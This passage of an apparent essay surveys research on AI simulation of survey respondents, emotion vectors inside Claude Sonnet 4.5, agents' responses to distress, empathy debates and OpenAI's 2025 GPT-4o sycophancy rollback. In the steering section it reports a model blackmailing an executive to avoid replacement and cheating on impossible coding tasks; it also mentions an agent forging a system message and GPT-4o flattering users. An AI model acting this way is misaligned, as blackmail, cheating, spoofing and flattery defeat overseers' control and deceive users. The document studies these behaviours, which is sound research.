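| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only for scale, because travellers differ and no choice of room is correct for everyone. But people gave the most weight to the view, and none of the models did. A traveller who let one of the models book a room could easily pay for a club they never visit and get a view of the city.

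The wording explains part of this. When the researchers cut mentions of breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, Llama's valuation fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A hotel could exploit that by writing longer descriptions of whatever it wants to sell.

Information about the traveller had even larger effects. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. When it described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The figure is so high because the formula divides by the effect of price on the choices, which was almost zero. Ignoring price may be reasonable if the company doesn't mind, but real companies have travel budgets, and real students will sometimes pay a little more for a refundable booking.

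A British study, *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025), used better information about each person. Its data came from 561 people who had made hypothetical choices about home heating. The survey had three sets of six questions, and each question offered three options, such as a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump. The researchers gave four models various facts about each person and asked the models to predict the sixth choice in each set.

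The best model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 77 per cent of the answers correctly when given the person's first five choices. A conventional statistical model got 60 per cent, and guessing would give 33 per cent. But when given only age group, income, education and similar facts, DeepSeek-R1 got 47 per cent, the same as with no personal information. The 77 per cent result therefore depended on having already asked each person five very similar questions.

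Even with DeepSeek-R1, the shares of simulated people choosing each option differed significantly from the real shares in every condition. The models chose gas boilers and "no retrofit" too rarely, probably because training had pushed them towards socially approved answers. A government that relied on these simulations would underestimate how many households want to keep their gas boiler, and might be surprised by their anger when it tried to remove the boilers.

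### Predicting what people feel

Models are good at estimating how people, on average, rate the emotion in a word or picture. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) asked five models to rate words and images in the same way that large groups of people had. For words, GPT-4o's average ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with the human averages at 0.89 to 0.93. The match was weaker for arousal, or how stirred up something makes people feel, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.81 across the models and datasets.

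The human ratings had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of them. More importantly, these correlations are between averages. Ogg and colleagues ran each model twenty times to imitate a group of participants, and the simulated participants always disagreed with each other less than real participants did.

More varied answers might not fix the problem, because models also seem to draw sharper boundaries between emotions than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) compared 72 people in the United States with eight models, using 270 everyday scenarios written for the study and covering 15 emotions. Each person and model was asked to imagine being in the situation and feeling the named emotion, then to rate the situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it required.

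The researchers next tried to identify the emotion from the ratings alone. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.26 for people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models'. A person may feel guilty in one situation that is exhausting and in another that takes no effort. Compared with people's ratings, the models' ratings for different cases of guilt were more alike and further from their ratings for other emotions.

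Some of the variation in the human ratings could be noise, since each scenario had fewer than four raters on average. But individuals differed from one another in fairly consistent ways, and the result held up when the researchers allowed for sampling noise. Giving the models different nationalities made almost no difference. Some personality descriptions made the models' ratings more varied, but those that increased the variation most also moved the ratings further from people's.

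These studies cover what models output when asked about emotions. The next section covers efforts to find patterns inside a model that correspond to emotions.

Predicting resentment is harder than rating a word for sadness, because resentment depends on who is responsible. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) wrote 432 short scenarios in which two people agree to cooperate and one or both may break the agreement. They varied the outcome, whether it seemed fair, and who was accountable. Four models chose the main emotion from a list of six, and their choices matched the predictions of psychological theory 52 to 58 per cent of the time. Outcome and fairness clearly affected the models' ratings, but accountability had little effect.

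The models were small, and the correct answers came from theory instead of from the people involved, so newer models might do much better. The weakness with accountability is still serious, because a system must predict whom an angry person will blame to pass the content test.

### Simulating named people

The most ambitious studies try to simulate particular individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also filled in questionnaires and took part in experiments. The researchers then gave a model each person's interview and some of their questionnaire answers, and had it predict their answers to other questions.

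On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, the simulations were right 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent when they had only demographic information. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time, so the simulations came quite close to the best one could expect. But the interviews and questionnaires didn't improve predictions of economic choices with real money at stake, which seriously limits the use of simulated people to estimate what a loss is worth.

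In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results. They built simulations of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulations' average accuracy was 0.748. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. For a typical outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers was only about 0.20.

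Accuracy and correlation give such different impressions because a model can score well on accuracy just by predicting the answer most people give. Nearly everyone agrees that a surgeon should wash their hands, so a model can predict this answer for a thousand people without any information about them. Correlation measures how well the model predicts who will give a higher answer than others to the same question. The questionnaires made a clearer difference to correlation, which averaged 0.080 with no information about the person, 0.145 with demographic information alone and 0.197 with all the answers, which is still low.

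### The right average without the minority

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these kinds of success by splitting each answer into parts. In symbols, person $i$'s answer to question $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m_j + p_i + s_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $m_j$ is the average human answer to question $j$, and $p_i$ is person $i$'s general tendency to give high or low answers. The term $s_{ij}$ is the part particular to this person on this question, such as a special dislike of night flights, and $e_{ij}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

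In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, the particular views in $s_{ij}$ made up 54.8 per cent of the variation around the question averages, general tendencies 6.4 per cent and noise 38.8 per cent. A language model recovered only about a tenth of the variation in particular views, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. Most of the differences the model missed were therefore stable, and people would have expressed them again if asked.

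In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's individual predictions. The comparison slightly favors the average, which can't be calculated without asking some people first, but it still shows that the individual predictions added little.

An invented example shows what this can do to a minority. Five residents rate their annoyance at a new flight path from 0 to 10, and two models predict their answers.

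| | Real answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Resident 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Resident 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resident 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Resident 5 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| **Highly annoyed (8 or more)** | **1** | **0** | **1** |
| **Average error** | | **2.4** | **3.2** |

Model A gets the average right and has the smaller error, but it predicts no highly annoyed residents. Model B predicts the right number of highly annoyed residents but assigns the 9 to the wrong person. An airport that chose the model with the smaller error would choose Model A and conclude that nobody is highly annoyed.

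Which kind of mistake matters depends on the decision. Model B might be good enough for estimating how many people in a region need soundproofing, but using it to choose which houses to soundproof would send builders to the wrong ones. Fixing one kind of mistake doesn't fix the other. When researchers trained a model further on human answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the model recovered less than half as much of people's particular views as it had before.

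Real simulations often resemble model A. In Peng and colleagues' study, the simulated answers varied less than the human ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when models filled in personality questionnaires using people's social media posts. The models did better with people near the middle of each scale than with those at the ends, for whom they often predicted scores close to the average. When a system affects the public, the people at the ends may be the most important to know about, such as a passenger who is terrified by ordinary braking.

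### Using simulated answers

The plainest argument for simulation is that it saves time and money. Wang and colleagues note that it could cut data collection from weeks or months to hours. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, counting predictions of no difference as half right. This could be accurate enough to suggest which groups a researcher should talk to first. Anthis and colleagues (2025) defend the method in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, but they list lack of diversity, bias and a tendency to please the user among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

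Simulation could also give an early warning. If today's language models had existed when United wrote its rules for removing passengers, a manager could have asked one how the public would react if officers dragged a man off a plane. Almost any of them would have predicted outrage, and the manager could have changed the rules or at least asked some customers.

Simulated groups are much more useful when they predict trouble than when they predict calm, because they tend to leave out the people with the strongest reactions. They may also understate people's concerns about technology. The answers from Peng and colleagues' models were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive, than the answers of the people being simulated. A company seeking reassurance about automating a decision could therefore easily get it from a simulation.

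Models also have difficulty with new questions, and an early warning is most valuable before anyone has done a survey. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published this through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. The finding is still plausible, because a model has far more data to learn from on questions that pollsters ask every week.

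The best moral argument for simulation is that many affected people currently have no say. The taxi's simplest cost function gave the cyclist's fear a weight of zero, and even a rough estimate would probably be better. But Peng and colleagues found that their simulations were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views. Companies and governments often fail to consult at least the first two groups. Simulation is also cheap enough to become an excuse for not consulting the people affected. A council that would have been embarrassed to approve a flight path without surveying residents may feel comfortable doing so after simulating ten thousand of them.

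A better plan is to combine simulated answers with real ones. Statisticians can simulate the whole population, interview a random sample and use the differences to correct the simulation. If the correlation between simulated and real answers to a question is $r$, then at best $n$ interviews become as informative as

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

If a model's answers have a correlation of 0.20 with people's answers, adding them to 1,000 interviews makes an estimate about as precise as 1,042 interviews would, compared with about 1,960 at a correlation of 0.7. A model can therefore replace very few interviews at the correlation Peng and colleagues measured, though this could change quickly if correlations improve.

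Better predictions wouldn't give a model authority to speak for anyone. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a resident would accept £3,000 in return for allowing flights before six in the morning. The airport still doesn't have the resident's agreement, just as correctly guessing David Dao's price wouldn't have entitled United to take his seat. The resident may want to bargain, talk to the neighbours first or refuse on principle, and is entitled to do so even if the model predicts their final decision perfectly.

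Ordinary surveys have part of this problem too, since nobody elects the thousand people in a poll and their answers don't bind anyone else. But each respondent speaks for themselves, so the answers are evidence of what some real people think. Pew Research Center, which has tested simulated respondents but doesn't use them in its reports, said in May 2026 that asking real people about their views is a core philosophical point of polling. Pew holds this view even though it expects that AI may imitate people's answers more accurately in time, so its objection doesn't depend on current error rates.

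Simulation also does badly on the error test by default, because residents who never learn that a model answered for them can't object when it gets them wrong. An airport could reduce this problem by publishing the simulated answers, inviting residents to dispute them, and interviewing a random sample of those who don't respond.

Real people can also reject the question. In the water survey, the models had to end with a yes or a no. A villager asked how much compensation they would take for early flights can reply that the airport promised not to have early flights. A language model might well produce this reply, which an annoyance score from 0 to 10 can't express. The airport could have a model list complaints residents might have, then ask the residents which ones they share and what is missing.

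## Emotion representations inside a language model

Researchers can also look inside a language model as it processes text to study how it produces its answers, which they can't learn just by comparing those answers with people's. When a villager writes that the airport has broken its promise, the model turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Some pattern in those numbers might represent the villager's anger.

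In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

### From stories to vectors

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to show it through details such as sweating palms or a shaking voice. Without this ban, the researchers might have found only the pattern for the word "afraid", not the one for fear itself.

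They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations about two-thirds of the way through its processing. They skipped the opening of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear, and averaged the rest. If $\bar{x}_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{x}_k$$

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The invented example below covers three emotions and uses three numbers instead of the thousands in a real model.

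| Emotion | Average activations | After subtracting the common part |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (9, 4, 1) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Angry | (9, 1, 4) | (0, −1, 2) |
| Calm | (9, 1, 1) | (0, −1, −1) |

The first number is high in every story, so it drops out. A new passage's score on an emotion is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in that emotion's vector. A passage with activations (3, 5, 1) scores 9 on "afraid", −3 on "angry" and −6 on "calm".

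Some of the emotion vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main patterns of variation, and removed them from the vectors.

Next they scored a large collection of documents that had not been used to make the vectors. Each vector scored highest on passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also worked on messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose coworker had used the user's project to win a promotion.

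### A change of dose

These results could still mean that the vectors respond only to upsetting words. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, reports that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. Since the other words stayed the same, the change must reflect what the number means for someone taking the drug.

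In another version, the user feels great, says all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more of the drug. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, even while the model was still reading the user's message. This user isn't terrified, and Sofroniew and colleagues think the vector here reflects an assessment of the situation rather than the feeling the speaker expresses.

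That is useful in a medical emergency, but it makes the vectors harder to use as a measure of what people feel. If a taxi company scored its passengers' messages with the vectors, a passenger who cheerfully described a near miss might get a high score for fear. The score would reflect the physical risk more than the passenger's emotional response.

None of these checks compared the vectors with the reported feelings of real people. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories, so the vectors capture what it associates with each emotion, and models' ratings separate emotions more sharply than people's do. The vectors carry over to new text, but this meets only part of the tracking test. To complete it, researchers would need people to describe something that had happened to them and report separately how they felt.

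### Steering

The evidence on the use test is much stronger, because the researchers could change a vector's activity directly and see what happened. This technique, known as steering, adds some of the vector to the model's activations as it works:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, n\, \hat{v}_e$$

Here $x$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{v}_e$ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, $n$ is the typical length of the activations at that stage, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the emotion.

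In the first steering experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted by someone to defrauding elderly people. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead over another would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time.

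Steering also affected more serious decisions. In one test scenario, the model handles email at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. Cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly rose from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent as the strength of "desperate" went from −0.1 to 0.1. Some of the steered transcripts showed no sign of desperation in the text.

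Steering can also change how the model treats a frightened person. One user wrote that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained how coincidences can look like predictions. When steered toward "loving", it called the paintings a "profound gift". When steered away from "calm", it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

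The vectors therefore pass the use test, but it also matters whose emotion they represent. In these experiments, they mostly affected the character the model was playing, the AI assistant. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's plea to a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and again when the model planned to blackmail the executive.

### Whose emotion a vector represents

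To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different tone, including one from a user fired without warning after fifteen years. The emotion vectors' scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with their scores just before the reply (0.11). Scores during the reply correlated more strongly with those just before it (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59). So the vectors mostly reflect the user's apparent emotion while the model processes the message, and they have switched to the tone of the reply by the time it starts to answer.

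The model can also track the emotions of two people within one text. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people felt different emotions, each followed by a sentence that referred back to both. When "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector became active again and the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

Another experiment used conversations between a human and an AI assistant, each assigned an emotion at random. For example, an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. Because the two emotions varied independently, the researchers could calculate four sets of vectors, which fell into two kinds.

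| | While the human speaks | While the assistant speaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Human's emotion** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **Assistant's emotion** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker sets were very similar to each other, as were the two other-speaker sets. But present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, which means adding one hardly changes the score on the other. The pattern was the same when the speakers were labeled "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model thus represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, but the researchers found no vectors specific to the user or to Claude.

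When an AI system composes its answer to an affected person's complaint, that person is the other speaker. The researchers steered the model towards blackmail and cheating with vectors made from stories, and these vectors resemble the present-speaker vectors. Those results therefore don't show that a user's distress, as the model represents it, changes what the model does for the user. The other-speaker vectors also seem to mix the other person's emotion with how the present speaker might react to it, so a high sadness score could partly reflect the comforting words that usually follow.

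Many affected people are not in the conversation. In one transcript, a user asked for ways to keep young, low-income players spending money on a mobile game with gambling elements. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed in its reasoning the ways this could harm the players, and the model refused. The anger was an onlooker's moral response on the players' behalf, and it might be quite different from their own response, since some of them may have been enjoying the game.

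### No lasting record of one person

Sofroniew and colleagues caution that the vectors do not, by themselves, persistently track any one person's emotional state. They mainly represent the emotion that helps the model predict the next few words. The "sad" vector may therefore become less active during a cheerful sentence, even if the person reading it has just had terrible news and is still sad. Similarly, if a cyclist sends a taxi company four furious paragraphs and signs off with "kind regards", a score taken at the end might wrongly suggest that the cyclist is fairly content.

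The model doesn't need a constant signal to use earlier information, because it can look back at the cyclist's first paragraph whenever that becomes relevant. One test compared two versions of a message in which a user said their marriage had been going really well or really badly lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. A small difference in the "happy" vector persisted through the description of the party and became pronounced just before the reply.

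The researchers also looked for a lasting signal. They trained a classifier on conversations in which characters felt an emotion but hid it or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76 per cent of cases when the character was hiding it and 39 per cent when the topic was neutral. Guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations. A lasting signal may still exist in a form that these methods can't detect.

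This means an airport couldn't use the vectors alone to track a resident's distress over a year and would have to keep its own record. The vectors also do badly on the error test, because a resident will never see a score calculated from activations and so can't dispute it, as they could a sentence such as "you seem angry about the noise."

The list of 171 words includes "resentful", "indignant" and "outraged", but scores for these words don't meet the content test because they don't show whom the villager resents. Other activations in the model may contain that information, which would explain how models can write sensible replies to complaints. In that case, the vector is only one part of the model's representation of the villager's response.

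### Expressed distress and a decision to help

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether another party's distress changes what a model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, a programming task that would fill the roughly 12 minutes left in its session. Another AI agent, which was working on a mathematical proof, then sent it a message. Opus could reply or continue its task.

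The message came in five versions that expressed increasing distress, and the other agent's profile named one of five models. The researchers ran each combination 30 times, for 750 decisions. A separate model rated the distress in each version from 0 to 3.

| Distress | Part of the message | Rating | Replies out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Making steady progress" | 1 | 2 (1.3%) |
| Mild | "slower going than I'd hoped" | 1 | 0 (0%) |
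| Moderate | "it's just not clicking. Regrouping now." | 2 | 1 (0.7%) |
| High | "I'm getting pretty frustrated" | 2 | 142 (94.7%) |
| Extreme | "Exhausted and demoralized" | 3 | 150 (100%) |

The reply rate jumped from almost zero to almost 95 per cent between two messages with the same distress rating. The scale had only four points, so it may have hidden a real difference in distress. But the messages also differed in how much help the agent seemed to need. In the moderate one, the agent was regrouping, which suggests that it could manage, while in the high one it had been stuck for hours and was starting to doubt that it could finish. Opus may have been responding to the need rather than the distress. Researchers could separate the two by adding a cheerful agent that is completely stuck and a miserable one that is making good progress.

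"Helping" here meant only sending a reply, and the set-up made replying an obvious option. In a longer version, Opus worked in a live session and could read a struggling agent's posts on a shared channel. It comforted or praised the other agent in 15 per cent of sessions and offered to help in 3 per cent. Agents that posted constantly got even less support. Grok 4.3, a model from another company, sent 6,730 messages as the struggling agent over 80 sessions with other models and received support in only one. One agent that ignored it seems, from its reasoning, to have taken the updates for noise. An AI system could dismiss a resident who complains to an airport every day for the same reason.

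Opus passes the use test in a narrow sense, because changing the expressed distress (or the need that went with it) changed its decision. But Cassel and colleagues didn't examine its activations, so we don't know whether anything like an emotion vector produced the replies. A future study could suppress the other-speaker vectors for distress and see whether the model still answers.

The main limitation is that the recipient was an AI agent sending scripted messages. A model might treat a frightened passenger quite differently, since developers train it mainly to help people. Cassel and colleagues also say apparent concern for other agents could come from general helpfulness or from following human norms.

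Even if the result carried over to people, it would concern the distress they express, which can differ from what they feel. A passenger who plays down a bad scare would be treated like the agent that was "regrouping". Other people could learn to exaggerate their distress. In another of the researchers' experiments, an agent that wanted space on a shared computer sent its rival a fake system message telling it to cancel a job.

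### The argument that empathy requires feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything. Some philosophers and psychologists think a system without feelings lacks something essential, even if it recognises other people's feelings very well.

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues this for medicine. It describes clinical empathy as imagining what a moment is like for a particular patient, guided by the doctor's own emotional reactions to that patient. If a patient sounds very anxious when mentioning that a headache keeps coming back, a doctor who resonates with the anxiety will notice that this part of the story matters. The patient senses this and reveals more. The paper also cites evidence that patients who perceive empathy are more likely to follow their treatment and cope better with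 a cancer diagnosis.

On their view, AI cannot do this. It has no emotions that could resonate with a patient's, so it can only apply general rules to a case. It also does not intend to help, so any help its response gives is partly an accident.

The medical evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because it concerns what patients perceive. Patients do better when their doctor seems worried about them, and a machine might be able to seem worried too. Montemayor and colleagues object that this would be manipulative, since it would trigger a response that only a being attuned to the patient should trigger. That is a good reason not to deceive patients, but it doesn't show that the machine has misunderstood them. Researchers can also test the claim that a system is right only by accident, because such a system should start to fail with new kinds of patients.

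The psychologist Anat Perry argued in a 2023 article, quoted in Tagesson and Stenseke's *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024), that human empathy is valuable partly because it is demanding and limited. AI doesn't devote time or emotion to anyone in particular, so its sympathy can't show that a person matters to it. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) similarly proposes that genuine human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. For example, a friend who gives up an evening to listen to you will probably help you next month as well.

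There is good evidence that people care whether a response comes from a human. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (Steigman, 2025) reports on nine studies by Perry and colleagues with more than 6,000 participants. People found a response more supportive and caring if they believed a human had written it, even when the words were identical. Since identical words express the same understanding of the person's situation, participants must have missed something else in the responses they believed came from an AI, such as effort or commitment. Opus gave up time that its own task needed when it replied to the struggling agent, but nobody has shown that missing a deadline matters to a model the way losing an evening matters to a friend.

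### Replies to the argument

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, asks whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, and deliberately leaves aside whether AI can be empathic. They cite a study in which health professionals preferred ChatGPT's bedside manner to that of doctors answering the same questions online. In their own informal tests, ChatGPT kept expressing empathy and didn't favour one group over another. They also see dangers, including a system so accommodating that it validates someone's wish to exploit a partner.

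If AI can help people in this way, feeling isn't necessary for every benefit of empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that people who say AI can't be empathic because it can't feel are applying a stricter standard than health care usually does. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and AI could plausibly meet that definition.

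*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the right standard depends on the task. In psychotherapy, it may be essential that patients feel cared for as well as assisted. A family that needs soundproofing mostly needs the airport to understand how the noise affects them and to pay for the windows. If the airport has broken a promise, the family may also want an apology, which is worth much less from a system that feels no regret.

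### Knowing, feeling and being moved

Part of this dispute is about what "empathy" means. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes a proposal by the psychologist Mark Davis and his co-authors to use more precise terms for the different things people call empathy. These include working out what another person thinks or feels, having a similar feeling in response, and wanting to relieve the person's suffering. In humans these often occur together, but they can also occur separately.

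| | Knows what the other feels | Feels something similar | Is moved to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con artist who looks for lonely victims | Yes | No | No |
| Baby who cries because another baby is crying | No | Yes | No |
| Witness who is too upset by a crash to stay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calm paramedic | Yes | No | Yes |

Montemayor and colleagues give a real case like the first one. They say that psychopathic patients recognise emotions very well but completely lack the remorse that goes with emotional empathy, and they fear that AI could turn out the same way. Psychologists disagree about how well people with psychopathy read emotions, especially fear. But the argument requires only one person who reads others accurately and doesn't care about them. Successful con artists are good candidates, because their fraud depends on knowing that their victims are lonely.

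So a person can know what someone else feels, and even help them as the paramedic does, without sharing the feeling at the time. One could object that the con artist and the paramedic have both been lonely or afraid at some point, while a language model has only read about these feelings. Perhaps nobody can fully grasp fear without having felt it. Even so, someone who had never been afraid could learn what frightens people, how they behave when frightened and what calms them down, and most decisions about affected people depend on this kind of knowledge.

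If representing a feeling required having one, only the content test would be affected. Observers can check the other three tests from outside, and the results would be the same whether or not the system felt anything. The content test concerns what a response is about, and someone might argue that only a being capable of resentment can understand what it is to be wronged. On this view, a model could correctly name the airport, the promise and the flights at five in the morning, and still not understand why they are a grievance.

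That would make the content test much harder. A lawyer who has never resented an airport can currently pass it by listening carefully to the villagers. A stricter version might suit a therapist, but it would exclude many people who represent others well.

Being moved by people's emotions matters more for how they are treated than representing those emotions does, but none of the tests requires it. A con artist would pass the use test, because he uses his victim's loneliness to decide what to do next. A taxi company could accurately predict its passengers' fear and use the predictions to charge nervous people more for a gentle ride.

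## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

A company that can predict how people will feel about a decision can also try to change how they feel without changing the decision. Its software can do this even if nobody at the company intends it. When engineers train a program to get good reactions, the training favours whatever produces them, which may be better treatment or flattery. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was a well-documented example in April 2025.

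### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* added detail three days later. Sycophancy here means flattering users, or agreeing with them when they need correction.

Late in training, OpenAI has a model write responses, rates them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

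OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model could give either of two replies.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

The flattering reply wins once the main signal's weight falls below about 57 per cent, although neither reply has changed.

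The updated model flattered people, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The BBC reported that ChatGPT told a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

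The problem had got through several checks. The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check on the update because OpenAI had just trained the model to elicit them.

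OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings look good. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users pushed back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that some users had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and that their feedback had shaped later models, which let users adjust those qualities. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The users who had objected to losing GPT-4o were attached to a version without the April update, so their loyalty doesn't show that they would have wanted the update back.

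### How much was the users' doing?

Later research only partly supports the explanation that the model learned to flatter because people like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgments about chatbot responses. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often in cases where the user was right. When users made moral claims that didn't hold up, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to a public website that compares chatbots, but −2.3 points in a collection designed to study diverse values across five countries. How much people reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who is asked and how.

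Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This is good evidence that much sycophancy comes from earlier training. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because these were small models trained on fixed sets of paired answers, whereas OpenAI had added its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of a model whose sycophancy other signals were limiting.

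Memory may matter too, as OpenAI suspected. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Four ways to halve a distress score

The general problem is easier to see outside a chatbot. Suppose a city pays a bus operator according to how many passengers report distress after a hard stop. The number of reports in a month is

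$$R = n \cdot s \cdot d \cdot c$$

where $n$ is the number of passengers who go through a hard stop, $s$ is the share who find it distressing, $d$ is the share of those who are still distressed the next day, and $c$ is the share of those who report it. With 1,000 passengers and shares of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the operator receives 200 reports.

Before the city sets the target, the number of reports is an excellent proxy for hard stops. If the shares are the same everywhere, routes with 500, 1,000 and 1,500 passengers in hard stops produce 100, 200 and 300 reports, so the two are exactly proportional. But this depends on nobody having a reason to change $s$, $d$ or $c$, and the target gives the operator one. The table shows four ways for the operator to halve its score.

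| | In a hard stop | Distressed at the time | Still distressed next day | Report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Brake more gently | 500 | 250 | 200 | 100 |
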